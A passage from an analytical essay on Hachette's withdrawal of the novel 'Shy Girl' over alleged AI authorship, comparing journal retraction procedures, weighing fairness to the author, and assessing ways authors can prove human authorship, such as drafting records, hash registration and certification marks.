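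They would treat detector results as "hints, not verdicts". COPE also has a flowchart for accusations that begin on social media, as the ones against *Shy Girl* did. COPE's *How to respond to whistle blowers* advises telling the publisher and its communications team, and agreeing on a process before any accusation arrives. Hachette could have had a process ready by January 2026, when the frankie's shelf video came out, but has never mentioned having one.

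A journal has more choices than keeping an article or removing it. According to Inman's summary of COPE's guidelines in *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, an editor retracts an article when there is clear evidence that it is unreliable or that somebody committed misconduct. If the concerns are serious but the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an "expression of concern", which warns readers without reaching a finding. Trade publishing has no standard equivalent of this notice.

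Some of the journal rules count against Ballard. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that the 2025 guidelines also recommend retraction for undisclosed AI involvement and when "authorship of the publication cannot be verified". Under the second rule, an editor could retract an article without proving who wrote it. A publisher that followed COPE's guidance strictly might still have withdrawn *Shy Girl*, but only after asking its author.

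In practice the journals' procedure is less orderly than the flowcharts. Talbot (2025), in *Ethics Clinic*, reports a discussion of real cases at a meeting of science editors. In one, a peer reviewer had put a confidential manuscript through an open AI checker without permission, and the checker reported 75–82% AI text. The editors' first concern was whether the journal had a policy on what authors and reviewers could do. In another, the Association for Computing Machinery flagged many conference papers that the organisers had already accepted. The organisers asked for a second check with different software, and eventually removed some papers and kept others on condition that the authors supplied an AI disclosure.

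Those papers were in much the same position as *Shy Girl* because the checks came after acceptance and shortly before publication. The organisers still found time to treat papers differently. The lesson for the association was to choose one standard detector, tell people which one it was and finish every check before anyone accepts a paper.

Doctors and engineers may rely on a research paper, so journals have a duty to correct the record, and they normally keep retracted articles online with a notice attached. Nobody will come to harm by relying on a horror novel, so there is less reason to act quickly against one, though Hachette also has more freedom than a journal to decide what it sells.

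### The case for Hachette

Readers had good reason to care how the book was written. The thriller writer Bartz (2026) argues in *The 'Shy Girl' Fiasco Shows Why Trust in Writers Is Plummeting* that most readers want disclosure when an author has used AI, and that doubt about who wrote a book erodes their trust in writers in general. The Authors Guild, which usually sides with authors against publishers, agrees that readers feel cheated when a book they thought a person had written turns out to be AI-generated. A publisher that kept selling *Shy Girl* despite serious doubts would have been charging readers for a book it could no longer vouch for.

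Hachette was also short of time. American shops were due to receive the book within weeks, and a book is much harder to withdraw once it has gone on sale. If much of the text was AI-generated, the company might not have been able to protect it under American copyright law. Authors also have no right to a place on a publisher's list. Publishers drop books because of weak sales or a change of editor, usually without a hearing, and it would be odd if an author accused of using AI had more protection than one whose books sold poorly.

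Ballard's own explanation may be Hachette's best argument. In it, she does not claim that humans wrote the whole text, so the book may well contain AI text whether she or her critics are right. Hachette could reasonably have concluded that it did not want to publish the book either way and did not need to find out who was responsible.

American law has a parallel too. In Codd v. Velger (1977), the Supreme Court refused a hearing to a dismissed police officer because he had never claimed that the damaging report in his file was false. A hearing exists to settle disputed facts, so none is needed when nobody disputes the fact that matters.

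### The case against

But Ballard did dispute the most damaging claim, that she had used AI herself. Her reply could have affected not only whether Hachette published the novel but also how it described its decision, whether it asked for money back and whether the novel could be saved. In January she had said only that AI use was possible. If Hachette relied on that comment, the obvious next step would have been to ask her a follow-up question.

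McIlroy, who helped bring the story to the newspaper, says there has to be "an underlying presumption of innocence" when a detector flags a book. He accepts that publishers have a responsibility to readers but considers their responsibility to authors just as important. His view deserves some weight because he believed the detector results and still thought Hachette had treated Ballard badly. A presumption of innocence mainly limits what a publisher should say or imply about the author, and doesn't oblige it to publish a book it doubts.

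Rachel Noorda, the book industry researcher, told Publishers Weekly that accusations of AI use are very difficult to prove and that some will inevitably fall on authors who did not use it. This is a good reason to have a procedure even if Hachette was right about *Shy Girl*. A publisher that cancels books without one will also cancel an innocent author's book whenever the accusation looks similar.

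Foster argues that the process was unfair whatever Ballard did, because online readers had reached a verdict before any institution investigated, and Hachette then ratified it. This describes the online argument fairly, but the claim about Hachette goes further than the evidence, because nobody outside the company has seen its analysis. So does a memoirist's complaint in Fortune that Ballard's deal was "gone on a percentage". Hachette may have relied on a percentage, on its editors' reading, on Ballard's comment or on all three. Foster also says that Hachette had never ruled out AI-assisted books and asked only for disclosure. However, the American company's guidance told authors that their work must not be "generated by AI technology", although it is unclear whether that bound Ballard.

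Some critics accuse publishers of a double standard. In October 2026, The A.V. Club's *Read This*, a summary of a WIRED feature, described bestselling authors' anonymous complaints about AI at the Big Five publishers. One author said that a publisher's marketing copy contained invented quotations from their own novel. Such complaints make it harder for publishers to present themselves as defenders of human creativity, but they are less relevant to fairness, because readers buy a novel for its prose, not its back-cover text. Hannah Bowman, a literary agent, concluded in Publishers Weekly that everyone involved in making a book should be open about the AI tools they use.

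On the whole, Hachette had enough reason to stop selling the book while it investigated. The known facts do not show that it had enough reason to make the decision final within a day of the newspaper's call, if that is what happened, or to leave the public guessing what it had concluded about Ballard.

### What could Hachette have done instead?

Postponing the American edition and pausing British sales would have protected readers just as well in the short term. Hachette had already changed the American publication date at least once. It would have had to give booksellers some explanation, and the newspaper would probably have reported the pause as a sign of guilt. But a publisher can cancel a postponed book much more easily than it can revive a cancelled one.

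Hachette could have asked Ballard for her drafts the same day, especially the manuscript from before the edit. She might have refused on legal advice, or no longer had the file. In either case, Hachette would still have had a doubtful text and no finding against her.

**An independent reading** would have taken longer. An outside reader could have compared the manuscript with the published text and run detectors on anything Ballard wrote before late 2022. The Caine Prize took a month to do something similar for a short story, and a novel would presumably take more time. Without the drafts, the outside reader could have judged only the style, which other readers and detectors had already done.

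Hachette would have taken Ballard's explanation most seriously by **re-editing the novel from an earlier manuscript**. If she wrote a complete draft and an editor then rewrote it with AI, a human editor at Wildfire could have gone back to the draft. Ballard would have kept her book, and Hachette would have had a text it could vouch for and protect by copyright. This would not have worked if the draft was lost or contained the same disputed passages. It also carried a commercial risk, because the draft might have been rather different from the novel Hachette bought, which thousands of readers had already rated.

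McIlroy suggested that Hachette **publish the book with a notice** and let readers judge. "Own your mistake," he wrote. The notice would have worked much like a journal's expression of concern, but it would have been difficult to word. A statement that the book contains AI text would treat a disputed fact as settled, and one that blamed an editor could lead the editor to sue. The safest version would report Ballard's own account, with her consent. Many readers would still have objected to paying $19.99 for the book, and the copyright problem would have remained.

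Hachette could have **withdrawn the book without implying blame** by changing only its press statement. It could have said that it was unable to establish how the text came to be written and had made no finding about the author. Instead it spoke of protecting "original creative expression", and many people concluded that the novel was AI-generated. A more careful statement would not have saved the book or silenced the accusations, but it would have made it harder for news outlets to report that conclusion as Hachette's finding.

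The best course was probably a combination of these. Hachette could have paused both editions on 18 March, sent Ballard the evidence that day and given her two weeks to reply. If she produced a convincing earlier manuscript, the company could have considered a new edit. Otherwise, it could have withdrawn the book and said plainly that it was still unclear who had used AI. Everything except the new edit could have been done before the American release.

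### What can an author prove?

Any fair procedure depends on the author having evidence to present. Noorda asked how writers who have not used AI will prove that their work is human, and nobody has a complete answer yet.

Most writers have only the record of their drafting that their software happens to keep. Andrea Bartz drafts her thrillers in Google Docs, which saves a revision history automatically. In *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, she passes on the advice to save each draft as a separate dated file, and quotes the novelist Vera Kurian, who argues that the way people write is more revealing than the words they end up with. Kurian types 50 to 60 words a minute, makes a lot of typos, pauses to think and goes back two paragraphs to correct a spelling, whereas text pasted from a chatbot appears all at once.

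Several companies now sell software based on this idea. 凤凰网, summarizing a WIRED report, lists Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Depending on the product, the software may record the author's typing, keep the document's history or register a cryptographic hash of the text, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single comma produces a different code, so an author who registers a hash can later show that exactly that file existed when the hash was registered.

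These tools are better at proving dates than authorship. ObraVera's developer acknowledges that its records show who registered a text and when, but not whether AI wrote it. Max Spero of Pangram sells a competing way of checking texts, but he is right that a person can copy out a chatbot's answer by hand or use a program that imitates typing. Someone determined to deceive could even add typos and pauses.

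Honest writers may not have complete records of their work. Many work in several programs, dictate notes into a phone or write by hand, so no single tool records everything. Others delete old drafts or lose a laptop. Thorough records therefore make an author more credible, but an author may lack them simply because they are untidy. SmarterArticles compares the file Jerry Falade assembled to the evidence in a fraud trial, and most first-time novelists don't write expecting to need such evidence. Ballard finished her book before February 2025, when a self-published author had much less reason to expect anyone to ask for proof.

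Records are also only partial evidence. A complete typing history from Ballard's computer could show that she wrote her draft gradually, but it would not show what an editor did to the file on another computer unless the editor had used the same software.

### Certificates of human authorship

A different approach is to certify the book in advance. The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other writers in March 2026. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub. That is a tiny fraction of books published in that period. The Society of Authors runs a British version, which Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* describes as relying on a signed declaration.

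Neither organisation certifies that it has examined the text. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains that the Guild checks an applicant's identity and relies on their promise that AI generated or modified no more than a trivial amount of the book. Non-members pay $10 a title. An author who lies breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be liable for consumer fraud.

Critics call this an honour system. The Guild replies that publishing contracts work the same way, since authors promise originality and no publisher "runs a scanner" before signing. Contracts do rely on that promise, but the claim about scanning is out of date, because a British publisher scanned Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel before buying it. A legal penalty deters only people who know their promise is false. If Ballard's account is true, she could have signed the declaration honestly in 2025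 and still put the mark on a book that did not qualify.

In its rule for heavy AI editing, the Guild tells authors to ask whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author. An editor who only corrected spelling clearly could not, but one who reworded most of a novel probably could.

Testing the text does not solve the problem either. A company called Verify My Writing, which uses Pangram's software to issue certificates, correctly classified two samples from Bartz, one she wrote and one ChatGPT wrote in her style. Then the critic Ron Charles submitted a 500-word article that ChatGPT had written from an interview transcript. He paid $10 and received a certificate for "100% Human Based" work within 90 seconds. Bartz added his experiment to her article and concluded that nobody can be sure without an admission or a leftover prompt.

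Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Bartz that the Guild was considering spot checks with the best available detectors and "a robust appeals process". But according to 凤凰网, she calls it an unreasonable burden to make writers provide extra evidence of human authorship, opposes compulsory use of the new tools and warns authors against accusing each other lightly. Jane Friedman doubts that publishers and agents will widely adopt any system that takes time or money from them.

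The Guild's position is in some tension with its own certification mark. Certification is voluntary now, but if enough authors obtain it, readers may begin to wonder about those who have not. The Reuters Institute notes that some writers already add typos and mannerisms on purpose so that their work looks human. An author who wrote every word could end up changing good sentences for the same reason.

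A publisher can ask for records without presuming that an author who lacks them is guilty. It could tell authors at signing which drafts to keep, ask whether anyone else has edited the manuscript and with what tools, and accept several kinds of evidence if a dispute arises. Asking about other editors would have been especially useful for *Shy Girl*, a self-published novel that someone else had worked on before Hachette bought it.
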